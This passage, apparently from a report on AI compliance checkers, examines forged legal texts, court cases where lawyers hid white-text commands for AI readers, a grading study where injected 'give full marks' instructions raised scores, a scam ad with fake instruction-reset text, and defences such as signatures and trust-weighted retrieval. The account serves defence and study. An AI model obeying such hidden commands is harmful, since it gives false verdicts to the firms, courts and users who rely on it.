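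Suppose the EU adopts the 96-hour limit and it takes effect, but the firm still uses a model trained before the vote. The agent fetches the new Article 33 from EUR-Lex. The text again conflicts with the model's training data, so the model rejects the genuine law and gives the firm the old 72-hour limit.

| | Forged copy, before any reform | Genuine copy, after the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline in the fetched text | 96 hours | 96 hours |
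| Deadline in the model's memory | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline in force | 72 hours | 96 hours |
| Answer from memory | Right | Wrong |
| Answer from the text | Wrong | Right |

The model can see only the first two rows, which are the same for the forgery and the genuine amendment. If the rest of the wording is also the same, the model has no basis for treating the two texts differently. If it rejects such a text with probability $r$, it gives the wrong deadline with probability $1-r$ for the forgery and $r$ for the amendment. These probabilities add up to 1, so a cue that reduces errors on the forgery increases errors on the amendment by the same amount.

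Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common forgeries are. Suppose 100 legal texts contradict a model's memory, and 95 are real amendments while five are forgeries. If the model rejected 83% of them, as DeepSeek-R1 did with the weakened GDPR duties, it would reject about four forgeries and 79 real amendments. These proportions are hypothetical, and a model might reject well-drafted amendments less often than clumsy forgeries. But legislatures amend laws all the time, and an agent searches the web partly to find changes made since its model was trained.

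Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi acknowledge that they assume each policy has a single correct version, which the models have memorised, and they say the method needs new testing where that doesn't hold. Their false-alarm rates are low because the test included no genuine text newer than the models' training.

Even the GDPR no longer fits the assumption very well. A model trained in 2026 has probably read many articles about the 96-hour proposal, so it may have learned both 72 and 96 hours as the deadline. It might then accept a forged 96-hour deadline more readily because it has seen that number before.

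Relying on memory limits the harm in this example. A firm that reports within 72 hours when it has 96 loses some time but breaks no law. If the reform had shortened the deadline to 48 hours, falling back on memory would make the firm late.

A model that finds a conflict can instead report both versions. For the breach question, it could give the page's figure of 96 hours and the 72 hours from its training, and recommend checking which is in force. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes reasoned in a similar way, with one analysis under the supplied policy and another under the law from its training. With the strongest cue, about 9% of its refusal passages did this. Settling the conflict requires evidence from outside the wording, such as who issued the text and when it took effect. Agreement among other web pages is not enough.

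### A test a firm can run

A firm can adapt Sadhu and colleagues' method to its own compliance checker by altering the rule, keeping the case fixed and seeing whether the verdict changes. The test needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works on a vendor's product.

The most useful test cases are ones where the verdict depends on the rule text. Suppose a company discovers a breach that puts its customers at risk, investigates without pause, and notifies the authority after 80 hours without explaining the timing. The tester writes down the expected verdict under each of several rule texts, then gives the checker the case with each text in turn and tells it to apply the text supplied.

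| Rule text supplied | Expected verdict |
|---|---|
| Article 33 as it stands, 72 hours | Non-compliant |
| Same text with 96 hours | Compliant |
| Same text with 48 hours | Non-compliant |
| Same text with notification made optional | Compliant |
| A rule about cookies | No applicable rule |
| No text | Rule missing |

The expected verdicts matter because OCS counts any change, legally correct or not. A checker that can return only "compliant" or "non-compliant" will fail the last two rows, and the firm should know that before relying on it.

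Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester should first run the unaltered version repeatedly. If the verdict flips in two of 20 identical runs, two flips in 20 runs with an altered rule are no evidence that the alteration had an effect. It also helps to include a case whose verdict should stay the same. A company that reported after ten hours complies with a limit of 48, 72 or 96 hours, so a different verdict would suggest that the checker is reacting to something other than the deadline.

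If the verdict on the 80-hour case never changes, the checker may be ignoring the text or overriding it from memory. Testing it with a made-up rule can help show which. The tester could invent a supplier contract that requires notice within 31 hours, which no model can have memorised, and try it on notices sent after 28 and 35 hours. If the checker gets both right, it can use a supplied rule, so memory is the more likely reason it kept applying the 72-hour limit in Article 33.

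The firm should then repeat the 96-hour version without the instruction to apply the text, and deliver it the way a web page would normally reach the agent. In the first round, a change to "compliant" was correct because it showed that the checker used the rule. In this round, the same change means that a forged page could mislead the firm, and the checker should instead warn that the deadline looks wrong. A checker that passes only the first round still needs rule text from a trustworthy source.

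Results depend heavily on the material, so a vendor's figures can't replace tests on a firm's own cases. When Sadhu and colleagues ran Llama-3.3-70B on a set of contract questions, changes to the rule altered 32% of its verdicts, compared with 8% in their main dataset. A firm could look for ideas on how to alter rules in LawShift, a benchmark on predicting court judgments after a change in the law. LawShift covers 31 types of statutory change, according to *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

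The altered rules belong in a separate test index. If someone leaves the 96-hour version of Article 33 in the live index, the firm has poisoned its own source. The test is worth repeating whenever the vendor changes the model. It is also worth repeating if the EU adopts the new deadline, because the checker would then have to accept the 96-hour text.

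## What happens when the document under review is rigged

Whoever submits a document for checking usually gains if the checker approves it. The supplier in the breach example, whose plan allows 96 hours where Article 33 allows 72, wins the contract if the plan passes. The supplier can also deceive the agent more easily than someone who plants a false guide on the web, because it knows in advance what the firm will ask.

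The supplier runs some risks that an anonymous website owner avoids. Its name is on the plan, and the firm keeps a copy. If someone finds hidden text in the file years later, they will have little doubt that the supplier benefited.

### Who gains from a false pass

Job applicants have the same motive, and the best numbers come from their resumes. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, by Bush and Gray, cites a study of nearly 200,000 real resumes, about 1% of which (roughly 2,000) contained hidden injections. More than 90% of those injections were invented facts, such as skills or jobs the applicant never had, rather than instructions to the screening AI.

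A supplier could do the same by adding an invisible line to its plan that promises notice within 72 hours. A person reading the plan would see no deadline, but the checker would find that the plan complies. A filter for commands would miss the line, just as it would miss a false rule. The line may also be quite effective, because models often judge from the facts of the case, as Sadhu and colleagues found.

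Vendor questionnaires, in which a customer asks a supplier about its security and legal compliance, seem an obvious place to hide instructions for an AI reviewer. No well-documented case seems to exist, but this is weak evidence that nobody does it. Courts publish their rulings, whereas a firm that finds hidden text in a questionnaire can choose another supplier without telling anyone. Bush and Gray think the larger risk may be outside court, such as in a demand letter written to mislead the recipient's AI, partly because lawyers' rules of professional conduct don't bind a business competitor.

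Sometimes the attacker benefits from an unfavorable review. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, give the example of US patents. Examiners search applications with an AI tool, and the rules let third parties add documents on earlier inventions to someone else's file. A competitor who wants the patent to cover as little as possible could hide an instruction in one of those documents without the applicant's knowledge.

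### The Brazilian cases

On May 12, 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers for hiding a command in the petition that opened their client's case. They used white letters on a white page to tell any AI to contest the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, whatever its user wanted. Sagin quotes the ruling at length in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*. The lawyers jointly owe 10% of the R$842,500.87 claim, about R$84,250 or US$16,000. The judge also reported them to the bar association.

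The defendant is the one who contests a petition, so the command's wording suits an AI drafting the defence better than one helping the judge. Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing* quotes the court's finding that the lawyers meant to influence any AI that the opposing party or the court used. The defendant never answered the claim, so there was no defence for the command to weaken. The judge fined the lawyers anyway, ruling that the offence was complete once they filed the document.

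Accounts differ on who found the text. Sagin writes that the judge noticed something odd about the document and changed the font colour. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1497* (2026) summarises a statement from the court that developed Galileu, an AI tool that Brazil's labour courts use. According to the statement, Galileu detected the text, alerted the judge and kept the text from being processed. Both accounts could be true if the alert came first and the judge then recoloured the text to confirm it, which is roughly how Zeller describes it. But the court has an interest in crediting its own tool, and Sagin warns lawyers against assuming that court systems filter out hidden text. In his view, the main protection is that a person must review the AI's output.

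News coverage can make this one case look like several. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* is dated November 1, 2026, but it describes the same hidden text and the same two lawyers. A separate but similar case comes from the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, the labour appeal court for the state of Bahia. An appeal dated May 6 contained a command, hidden by a lawyer below the signature, to grant everything the appeal requested.

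The Bahia ruling is clearer about how the court found the text. Galileu raised an alert for "anomalous imperative behaviour" (in translation) and highlighted two words of the hidden sentence. Staff pasted the appeal into Microsoft Word, where they could read the rest, and the court's technicians confirmed it. The judges fined the lawyer 10% of the value of the claim plus R$30,000, and notified the bar association, the federal police and federal prosecutors. The judge who wrote the ruling wanted to fine the client too, but her two colleagues outvoted her.

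The court ignored the command and decided the appeal on the evidence. It awarded the worker overtime pay that the lower court had refused, so the lawyer's appeal was strong enough to succeed at least in part without the command. The imperative wording evidently triggered Galileu's alert. It is unclear whether Galileu would also catch a hidden false fact like those in the resumes.

Other Brazilian courts have also had to deal with hidden commands. In June, a judge in the state of Paraíba imposed fines totalling R$32,800, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia, 2026) covers the Supreme Court's first case, in September. The lawyer admitted the tactic and blamed "anguish", and Justice Cristiano Zanin denied using AI for his votes. *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt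 injection* (Maia, 2026) reports that Justice Alexandre de Moraes imposed a R$5,000 fine a week later.

### The Connecticut case

Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, filed a motion in Connecticut's Superior Court on July 24, 2026. He had hidden instructions at the top and bottom of the motion telling any AI to agree with it and help reverse a clerk's decision against him. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) describes the text as 3-point white type. The lawyers Lee and Wood (2026) give the size as 4-point in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, and the ruling calls it tiny without giving a size.

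Judge Walter Spader found the hidden text without software. According to Bush and Gray, he was reading the filings on paper and noticed more white space than in Elliott's other documents. White letters are invisible in print but still take up space. If Elliott had hidden the text in a way that took up no space, Spader might well have missed it.

The court ordered Elliott to explain himself, and he responded by hiding more text in later filings. Most of it was jokes, including a greeting in which he hoped the reader couldn't see it. He told the judge that he had been auditing the court's AI systems and that the later messages were a joke. He argued to Koebler that either the court had no AI and the instruction did nothing, or the court had AI and the audit had proved it.

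That argument leaves out the opposing lawyers, who might have asked their own AI to summarize the motion. An audit also doesn't require telling the AI to take the auditor's side, since a harmless code word for it to repeat would have shown whether an AI was reading the filings. Spader didn't find the explanation credible, and pointed out that Elliott could have addressed the court's possible AI use in visible text.

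On August 6 Spader withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically, so Elliott must now file on paper, but the lawsuit continues. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the judge's reasoning that withdrawing permission was "the narrowest measure that reliably addresses the conduct". Paper filing also disables the attack, because a scan of a printed page contains no white letters for software to extract.

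The court does not use AI to review filings, so the instruction had no effect on any ruling. Spader does use AI for other work, and he had Google's Gemini translate the Parauapebas ruling. That ruling quotes the Brazilian lawyers' command in full, so Gemini presumably translated the command without following it.

As far as anyone knows, no hidden command changed the outcome of any of these cases, but a command that worked unnoticed would never lead to a fine. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes an earlier warning from the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel that invisible instructions could "skew a compliance check". The court cases show that people try to plant such instructions, but estimating how often they work requires an experiment in which researchers plant the text themselves.

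### Forty thousand grades

In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. They had models grade 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers on five criteria, for a total of up to ten points. Each model graded every paper ten times under each of seven conditions. In one condition the paper was clean, and in the other six it contained an instruction to give full marks, written as either a single sentence or a long paragraph and placed at the beginning, middle or end.

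Across roughly 40,000 trials, the instructions raised the frontier models' scores by about 2.6 percentage points on average, or a quarter of a point out of ten. One frontier model did noticeably worse than the others.

| Model | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Close to zero in almost all conditions |
| GPT-5.2 | Small in some conditions |
| Gemini 3 Pro | More than 10 percentage points when a long instruction stood at the beginning or middle of a research paper; little or none at the end |
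| GPT-4o mini | Nearly 20 points on average, and most for a long instruction at the end |

The long paragraph had more than twice the effect of the single sentence on the frontier models. It claimed authority over all earlier instructions and demanded full marks on every criterion, so either its length or its insistent wording could explain the difference. Position had no consistent effect. The Bahia lawyer's command was on the last page, where instructions had the least effect on Gemini 3 Pro and the most on GPT-4o mini. A firm that doesn't know how its own checker behaves therefore needs to inspect the whole document.

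An average can also hide a few complete failures. Suppose a paper normally gets 5 out of 10, and a model that obeys the instruction gives it 10. The average would rise by 2.6 percentage points if the model obeyed in about one trial in 19, or if it scored the paper slightly higher every time. A teacher might not care which of these happened, but a bank that approves or rejects loans would, because in the first case some applicants get a completely false result.

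The frontier models mentioned the injected instructions in only 1.4% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted them best, did so in only 0.1%. In Khodayari and colleagues' test on web pages, the closed-source models pointed out the injection in a quarter of trials. The tasks differ, and a model filling in a grading rubric may be less likely to comment on anything else. The long instruction also included a command not to mention it. A checker's failure to mention an injection is no evidence that the document had none.

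### How close grading is to a compliance check

A grader and a compliance checker both read a document from someone who wants a good result, apply criteria that someone else wrote, and return a verdict. The study is therefore better evidence about rigged documents than tests in which a model summarizes a web page. But the two tasks also differ, in ways that could make a compliance checker either easier or harder to fool than a grader.

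Grading an essay leaves more room for judgement than checking a deadline against a fixed limit. A model can add a point for depth of analysis without contradicting anything on the page, but to approve a 96-hour deadline under a 72-hour limit, it has to get the comparison wrong. If the checker has to quote both figures, that error should be harder to hide, even when the model has been ordered to approve the plan. The study may therefore overstate the danger for checks of this kind.

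Many rules are vaguer than that, however. Article 33 requires notification "without undue delay", and deciding whether a delay was undue is more like grading a paper than adding up numbers. Small effects also matter more when the verdict is pass or fail and the case is close to the threshold. A quarter of a point that would hardly matter to a paper with 5 out of 10 is enough to pass an application that is a quarter of a point short.

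Wanjura and colleagues also tested only crude attacks, which plainly demanded full marks, and they warn that more sophisticated ones could have larger effects. A supplier would probably do better with a believable statement, such as that the customer's legal department has already accepted the 96-hour deadline. Something similar happened without any attacker in the Erste Bank test, where the model marked a rule as compliant because the loan application already mentioned the exception. A false statement written to mislead the model could probably do the same, but the Wharton figures don't measure how often.

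All the models in the study are at least about a year old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the best current models. GPT-4o mini's result may still be relevant, because a firm that checks thousands of documents has a reason to use a small, cheap model.

### The advertisement that came with its own approval

*Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page that combined an order with a false statement. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its creator also hid text in it for an AI that reviews advertisements. The text was written to look as if the AI's old instructions had ended and new ones had begun. It also falsely stated that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement, and repeated the word "approved" several times.

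Unit 42 first reported the page in December 2025 and believes it was the first of its kind found in real use. It knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an advertising checker in operation. Because it can rarely see whether an attack worked, it ranks attacks by what the attacker wanted and puts this one in its second-highest category.

Fines and bar complaints may deter a lawyer, who signs the petition and has a licence to lose, but they are unlikely to deter a scammer, who can submit the same advertisement from a new account after every rejection. Even a low success rate per attempt may be enough for the scammer. An advertising platform therefore has to plan for many attempts by people it can't identify, while a firm with 20 known suppliers mostly doesn't.

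### When the checker can do more than return a verdict

In all these cases, the worst direct result would have been a wrong decision. A flaw in Vincent, the AI assistant of the legal research company vLex, could have had wider consequences. The security firm PromptArmor hid text in a document and uploaded it to Vincent, which responded with HTML. The user's browser ran it and displayed a fake vLex login window that the attacker controlled. PromptArmor informed vLex, which made changes before the findings were published.

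According to Lee and Wood, PromptArmor had disguised the text as a quotation from a witness, so Vincent included it when the user asked for the document's direct quotations. The damage came from the software around the model, which ran the copied text as code instead of only displaying it. The same weakness could have let an attacker steal session tokens, which keep a user logged in, or force downloads, according to Paubox's *Hidden prompt attack in legal AI tool exposes risk to law firms*.

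Lee and Wood, of the US law firm Jones Walker, use this flaw to argue that lawyers' research tools are a larger danger than rigged court filings. They rank three incidents. In Connecticut, no AI read the document. In Parauapebas, an AI was reading, but a filter stopped the text before it reached the model. Vincent read whatever a user gave it, and the browser acted on the output. In their view, the attack was the same each time, and the incidents differed only in whether anything screened the document before the model read it and in what the software could do with the model's answer.

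They are right about the second point. The same hidden paragraph can give a firm a bad summary in one tool and let an attacker steal a password in another, and a stolen password may open the files of every client. The number of users also supports their point. They put vLex's users at more than 200,000 law firms, bar associations and governments, so one flaw could affect far more people than one dishonest petition.

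The ranking is a less convincing guide to what is likely to happen. The Vincent attack was a demonstration by researchers, and vLex has fixed the flaw. The Brazilian lawyers and Elliott were real litigants who wanted to win, and others have since done the same. Lee and Wood treat the absence of AI in Connecticut's courts as temporary. If those courts start using AI to review filings, a motion like Elliott's would no longer be harmless by default.

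The contrast between filings and research tools also fails, because PromptArmor's text arrived in an uploaded document, and an opponent's court filing would have worked just as well. Vincent was dangerous because it could put working code on the user's screen, which a tool for extracting quotations doesn't need to do. This also qualifies Lee and Wood's advice to check the document as it enters rather than the answer as it leaves. Screening the document might have caught PromptArmor's text, but displaying the answer as plain text would have prevented the fake login even if the screening had failed.

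How much Lee and Wood's argument matters to a firm depends on what its checker can do. If the checker only returns a verdict on a supplier's breach plan, the main danger is a false pass, which the supplier wants and the firm may not notice until there is a breach. If the checker can also read the firm's email and submit notifications to the authority, a hidden paragraph in the plan could do much more harm than a wrong verdict, and their order of priorities is right.

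## How to authenticate an official document

When a firm uses an agent to check a supplier's breach plan against Article 33, it knows who sent the plan but may know much less about the origin of the copy of Article 33 that the agent fetched. An encrypted connection, a hash and a digital signature each provide part of that information, but each proves less than people tend to assume.

### What each check proves

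When an agent opens an "https" address, its software sets up an encrypted connection using a protocol called TLS. The server presents a certificate from an organisation that browsers trust, which shows that the server controls the domain in the address. Encryption then prevents anyone between the server and the agent from changing the page. If the domain is EUR-Lex's, the page came from EUR-Lex.

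A valid TLS certificate doesn't prove who wrote a page or whether it is accurate. Anyone who controls a domain can get a certificate for it, usually for free, so a hostile guide on a week-old site can have one too. The certificate is useful only when the agent's software also compares the domain with a list of official ones. The software has to compare the whole name because ownership depends on how the name ends, and an address that begins with the full name of EUR-Lex's site can still belong to someone else.

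A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. If $H$ is the hash function, $d$ is the file when somebody took the hash and $d'$ is the file the agent has now, the agent checks whether

$$H(d') = H(d).$$

Changing even one number in a file, such as 72 to 96, produces a completely different hash. A matching hash therefore proves that the file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, but not that the file was genuine then, because a forgery also matches its own hash. The agent also has to get the reference hash from a place where the attacker can't change it. If a site publishes a PDF and its hash on the same page, someone who breaks into the site can replace both.

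A hash matches only an exact copy of a file. The PDF of a law, a web page with the same words, and an accurate copy on a vendor's blog all have different hashes. A failed match means the agent has a different file, which may still state the law correctly.

A digital signature adds the issuer. The issuer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it publishes. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone can use the public key to check that signature:

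$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, H(d)), \qquad \text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, H(d'), \sigma) \in \{\text{valid},\ \text{invalid}\}$$

A certificate ties the public key to a named organisation, and the agent's software needs a list of the certificate issuers it trusts. If the signature algorithm is secure and the private key is still secret, a valid signature proves that the named organisation signed this exact content.

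| Check | What it proves | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | The page came from a server that controls the domain | A hostile file that someone uploaded to the domain |
| Hash | The file hasn't changed since somebody took the hash | A file that was false from the start |
| Digital signature | The holder of the issuer's key signed this exact content | A false or outdated document signed with the real key |

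### Hostile files on genuine government sites

Attackers have put files on official domains, in some cases to influence AI search. In July 2025, ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* described PDFs with fake customer service numbers on the sites of Pennsylvania's gaming regulator and several universities. ZeroFox, a security company, found dozens of these PDFs on the University of Michigan's shared drive, all less than a day old. The scammers wrote the files as questions that customers might ask and reposted the content on forums and in long lists of links.

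According to ZeroFox, assistants such as Gemini and Copilot score sources partly by domain, and addresses ending in .gov or .edu generally seem more trustworthy. ZeroFox concluded that the campaign was succeeding but gave no success rate. In December 2025 the security company Aurascape reported a similar campaign, in which AI assistants gave travellers scam phone numbers as airlines' official support lines. Some of the planted content was on compromised government and university sites. Both companies sell security products, but the hostile files are easy to confirm, and a much larger wave followed.

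From late November 2025, at least 38 .gov sites hosted or redirected to advertisements for pornography and other illicit content, according to SC Media's *AI-generated porn pushed via hijacked State.gov sites*. One was the Kansas attorney general's site. Lawrence Journal-World's *Kansas attorney general’s website hosts illicit content in apparent scam campaign* reports that the links there soon stopped working but were still visible on Google. Another was Reginfo.gov, a federal site about regulation that a compliance agent might consult.

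The attackers may have used public upload tools rather than breaking in. Gizmodo's *U.S. Government Websites Are Hosting PDFs Promoting Porn and Scams* reports that officials in Washington state blamed tools that let the public upload files, such as a group calendar at the Department of Veterans Affairs. California's Secretary of State pointed to a portal for submitting documents. Many of the files were on systems run by Granicus, a software supplier to government agencies. Aloha State Daily's *AI porn on state websites* (2025) reports that Granicus denied being hacked, then stopped uploaded documents from being publicly searchable.

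Attackers can also take over part of an official domain. *Widespread gov.br Subdomain Abuse* describes hijacked subdomains of the Brazilian government's domain that served fake government pages and sent visitors to gambling and scam sites.

None of these cases is known to have involved a false law. But someone could use the same upload form to put a PDF that gives firms 96 hours to report a breach on a regulator's site, and the agent would receive it over a valid encrypted connection. A list of trusted domains is therefore too broad. A firm can restrict the list to the sections where an authority publishes its legislation and guidance, which also keeps out the comments and applications that outsiders submit and many public bodies put online.

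### What governments already sign

The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) publishes federal laws and regulations. Its policy is to use checksums, a type of hash, for all its online content, and to give each PDF the digital signature of the Superintendent of Documents and a picture of a seal. GPO's *Digital Content Solutions* also offers other agencies an automated service for signing their own PDFs.

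A signed file can lose its signature and still display the seal. GPO explained in a 2019 help page that this happens when someone saves the file as a new one to add comments. An agent that looked only for the seal would accept a file that anyone could have edited. GPO noted in the 2020 edition of the page that text copied from a signed PDF, such as a quotation, also lacks the signature.

Since July 1, 2013, the electronic edition of the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, has been the authentic edition with legal effect, as the Publications Office of the EU explains in *Official Journal of the European Union*. The office now protects it with a qualified electronic seal, an organisation's digital signature that meets the strictest standard in EU law. A printed edition has legal effect only when the computer systems fail, and only until the electronic edition is available.

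Anyone can verify an edition with a free tool called CheckLex. The tool compares the PDF's fingerprint with the one in the signature and checks that an authorised signatory issued the signature, according to the Publications Office of the EU. It then displays the date and time of signing. CheckLex needs both the PDF and a signature file, so an agent that downloads only the PDF cannot use the tool to verify it.

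An agent that looks up Article 33 on EUR-Lex will often read a consolidated version, which merges a law with its later amendments into one document. Consolidated versions are usually the best guide to the current wording, but they have no legal effect. The authentic text is spread across the original law and each amending act.

The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* (2011) is a model law for US states. A state that adopts it must name an official publisher for each kind of legal material, and the publisher must give users a way to check that an official electronic record is unaltered. Courts then presume that an authenticated copy is accurate, and anyone who disputes this must prove it wrong. A commercial publisher may produce the text, but it can't be the official publisher.

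The model act doesn't require a particular technology. When the Uniform Law Commission drafted it, Utah used hashes to authenticate its administrative code and Delaware used digital signatures for its own. That flexibility was sensible for a law meant to last, but an agent that covers several states may need a different procedure for each.

The American Association of Law Libraries' *UELMA Enactments* lists 22 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. It omits Arkansas and Montana. Arkansas Code's *Uniform Electronic Legal Materials Act* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026, and the Montana Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* passed in 2025. At least 24 states have therefore enacted the law, but their versions don't all cover the same material. Connecticut's includes agency regulations and court decisions. California's covers only the constitution, statutes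 and codes, so an agent can't rely on it to authenticate a California regulation.

Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Most states in the AALL list expected no fiscal impact, and California estimated that its system would cost $135,000 to $165,000 to set up and $40,000 to $70,000 a year to run.

### Content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for recording where a file came from, which could in principle cover documents from any issuer. A C2PA file comes with a manifest that records its origin, each edit and who signed for each step. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) explains that software checks that the hash in the manifest matches the file and that the signer's certificate leads back to a trusted certificate issuer.

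Forging a manifest is infeasible under the usual assumptions about cryptography, but an attacker can easily remove one, change a deadline in the document and publish the result as an ordinary file. Since most files on the web never had a manifest, a missing one is not evidence of tampering. An agent could treat it as a warning only if the issuer were known to sign everything it publishes.

*AI Identity* (2026) reports that C2PA began a conformance programme in 2026 to test whether products from different companies work together. The paper also cites laws in the EU and California that require machine-readable labels on AI-generated content. These laws should help C2PA spread, but mainly as a way to label synthetic media, and they give a regulator little reason to sign its own guidance on breach reporting.

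*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes extending C2PA to pages written for AI agents. Each page would carry a certificate with the publisher's verified identity, a hash of the content, and references to the page's sources, which would have their own certificates. An agent could then follow a vendor's summary of Article 33 back to the Official Journal. The chain would prove which source the vendor named, but the agent would still have to compare the two texts to check that the summary was accurate.

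### Whether agents check any of this

There seems to be no published test of whether the popular agents verify signatures on the documents they fetch. The literature consists mostly of proposals. Xu and colleagues classed four defence papers as protecting the stored documents. Two are about provenance, and the other two trace a bad answer back to the passage that caused it.

An agent is unlikely to check a document's signature unless the developer adds that step. A signature applies to the exact bytes of a file, and the agent's software typically converts the file to plain text before the model sees it. Like the quotations copied from GPO's PDFs, the extracted text has no signature. A model that tries to judge authenticity from this text can only look for words such as "digitally signed by", which anyone can type.

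So ordinary software has to check the document before extracting text from it. The software can download the original file, verify the signature against a list of accepted issuers, and store the issuer, date and hash with every passage it extracts. When the agent later retrieves a passage, the software can confirm that it still belongs to a file that passed the check.

### A hash list for building rules

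A simpler version of this is for the firm to compile its own manifest of approved files and their hashes (unrelated to C2PA's manifests). *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested one on the UK government's guidance to its building regulations. The guidance suits such a test because it contains many exact values, such as the width of an escape stair, that an attacker could try to change.

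The test used LightRAG, which answers from passages and from a graph of facts it extracts from the documents. With only one planted passage per question, the system retrieved the planted text every time. With five, the attacker's value replaced the correct one for 33 of 150 questions (22%). Accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points under attack, but the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points, so a user couldn't have recognised the wrong answers by their tone.

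The manifest filter removed the text passages of every document that wasn't on the list. In the main configuration, this caused no measurable loss of accuracy on clean documents, although a variant that handled the graph differently lost 32 points. Because the filter didn't examine a document's contents, it would have removed a genuine amendment that nobody had registered as well as a forgery.

Yingyan He then tested that case by leaving a legitimate amendment off the list. Accuracy again did not measurably fall, because LightRAG had already copied the amendment's wording into the descriptions in its graph, which do not record their source. The excluded wording still reached the model for 14 of the 16 questions where this could be measured. Planted text had reached the model the same way. A firm that filters its documents therefore also has to filter every summary, graph and cached answer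 its software has made from them, or check each document before any of that processing begins.

The thesis covers one system, one model and one small collection, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. The leak could occur in other systems too, since any system that derives new text from its sources can lose the record of where that text came from.

### How RAGShield ranks by trust

A hash list gives only a yes-or-no result. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes assigning degrees of trust to documents in government RAG systems. Its first version, from April 2026, uses a document's attestation, with its signed hash, issuer and date, to place the document in a trust tier, each with a value $\tau$ between 0 and 1. If the only evidence is that the document arrived over TLS, its trust can't exceed 0.5.

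The system then ranks passages by

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \text{sim}(q,d)\cdot \tau(d)^{\alpha},$$

where $\text{sim}(q,d)$ is the similarity of the question and the passage, and $\alpha$ sets how much trust matters. If $\alpha$ is 0, trust has no effect and the ranking depends on similarity alone.

The earlier example of a poisoned search for the breach deadline shows what the formula changes. The similarities below are the invented ones from that example. Suppose Article 33 comes from a signed, fully trusted edition, the other four pages have only TLS, and $\alpha$ is 1.

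| Passage | Similarity | Trust | Score | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted guide: 96 hours | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.440 | 1 | 2 |
| Software vendor's guide: 72 hours | 0.84 | 0.5 | 0.420 | 2 | 3 |
| Law firm's FAQ: 72 hours | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.405 | 3 | 4 |
| Official text of Article 33: 72 hours | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.790 | 4 | 1 |
| News report on the Digital Omnibus | 0.74 | 0.5 | 0.370 | 5 | 5 |

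The model gets the top three passages, which now include the official text that the planted guide had pushed out. A small $\alpha$ is enough, since any value above about 0.16 puts Article 33 first.

But the planted guide is still in the top three. No value of $\alpha$ would remove it from among these five passages, because the formula multiplies the scores of all TLS-only pages by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. The guide leaves the top three only if the index has more signed passages on the subject or the operator gives the honest sites a higher tier.

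Raising $\alpha$ ranks signed passages higher even when they have little to do with the question. A signed document needs a similarity of just over 0.44 to outrank the planted guide when $\alpha$ is 1, but only 0.22 when $\alpha$ is 2. The model might then receive three authentic documents, two of which are about something else.

### What the first tests found

Patil tested the first version on 500 passages, with 63 attack documents from five tiers of attacker. The attacks succeeded 8% to 13% of the time without a defence, and none succeeded with RAGShield. In a separate test, an insider edited documents already in the index, and 17.5% of those attacks succeeded.

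The zero is weaker evidence than it looks because the signatures were simulated, so the test mainly confirms that a system told to reject unsigned documents rejects them. It did not test whether software could verify the signatures that real agencies use, with their different formats and expired certificates. Patil also simulated the rival defences, including RobustRAG, so the comparison with them is weak. The passages came from Wikipedia, so the test did not cover documents that can be repealed or that come into force on a set date.

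The attack's success rate without the defence is also low, at 13% or less, compared with about 90% for Zou and colleagues' attack, so the defence has had a fairly easy test. The work is by a single author, and nobody else seems to have reproduced the results.

The result for edited documents, 17.5%, is probably the most informative. It is higher than the undefended rate for planted documents, likely because a planted passage has to compete with the genuine one, while an edited passage replaces it. A check that runs only when a document enters the index can't detect a later edit. Comparing the hash again at retrieval would detect it, unless the insider can also replace the stored hash or sign the new text.

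### Why the bound can fail

The first version of RAGShield also offers a mathematical bound on the risk. If $p$ is the share of documents with an attestation, then

$$\text{attack success} \le (1-p)\times \text{baseline},$$

where the baseline is the success rate without a defence. With 80% of documents attested and a 13% baseline, the bound is 0.2 × 13%, or 2.6%. This would be a useful promise for a firm that can't get signed copies of everything.

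The formula is plausible for one kind of attack, in which the attacker tampers with documents chosen at random and the system rejects any attested document that has changed. Four in five attempts then target an attested document and fail, and the rest succeed at the usual rate.

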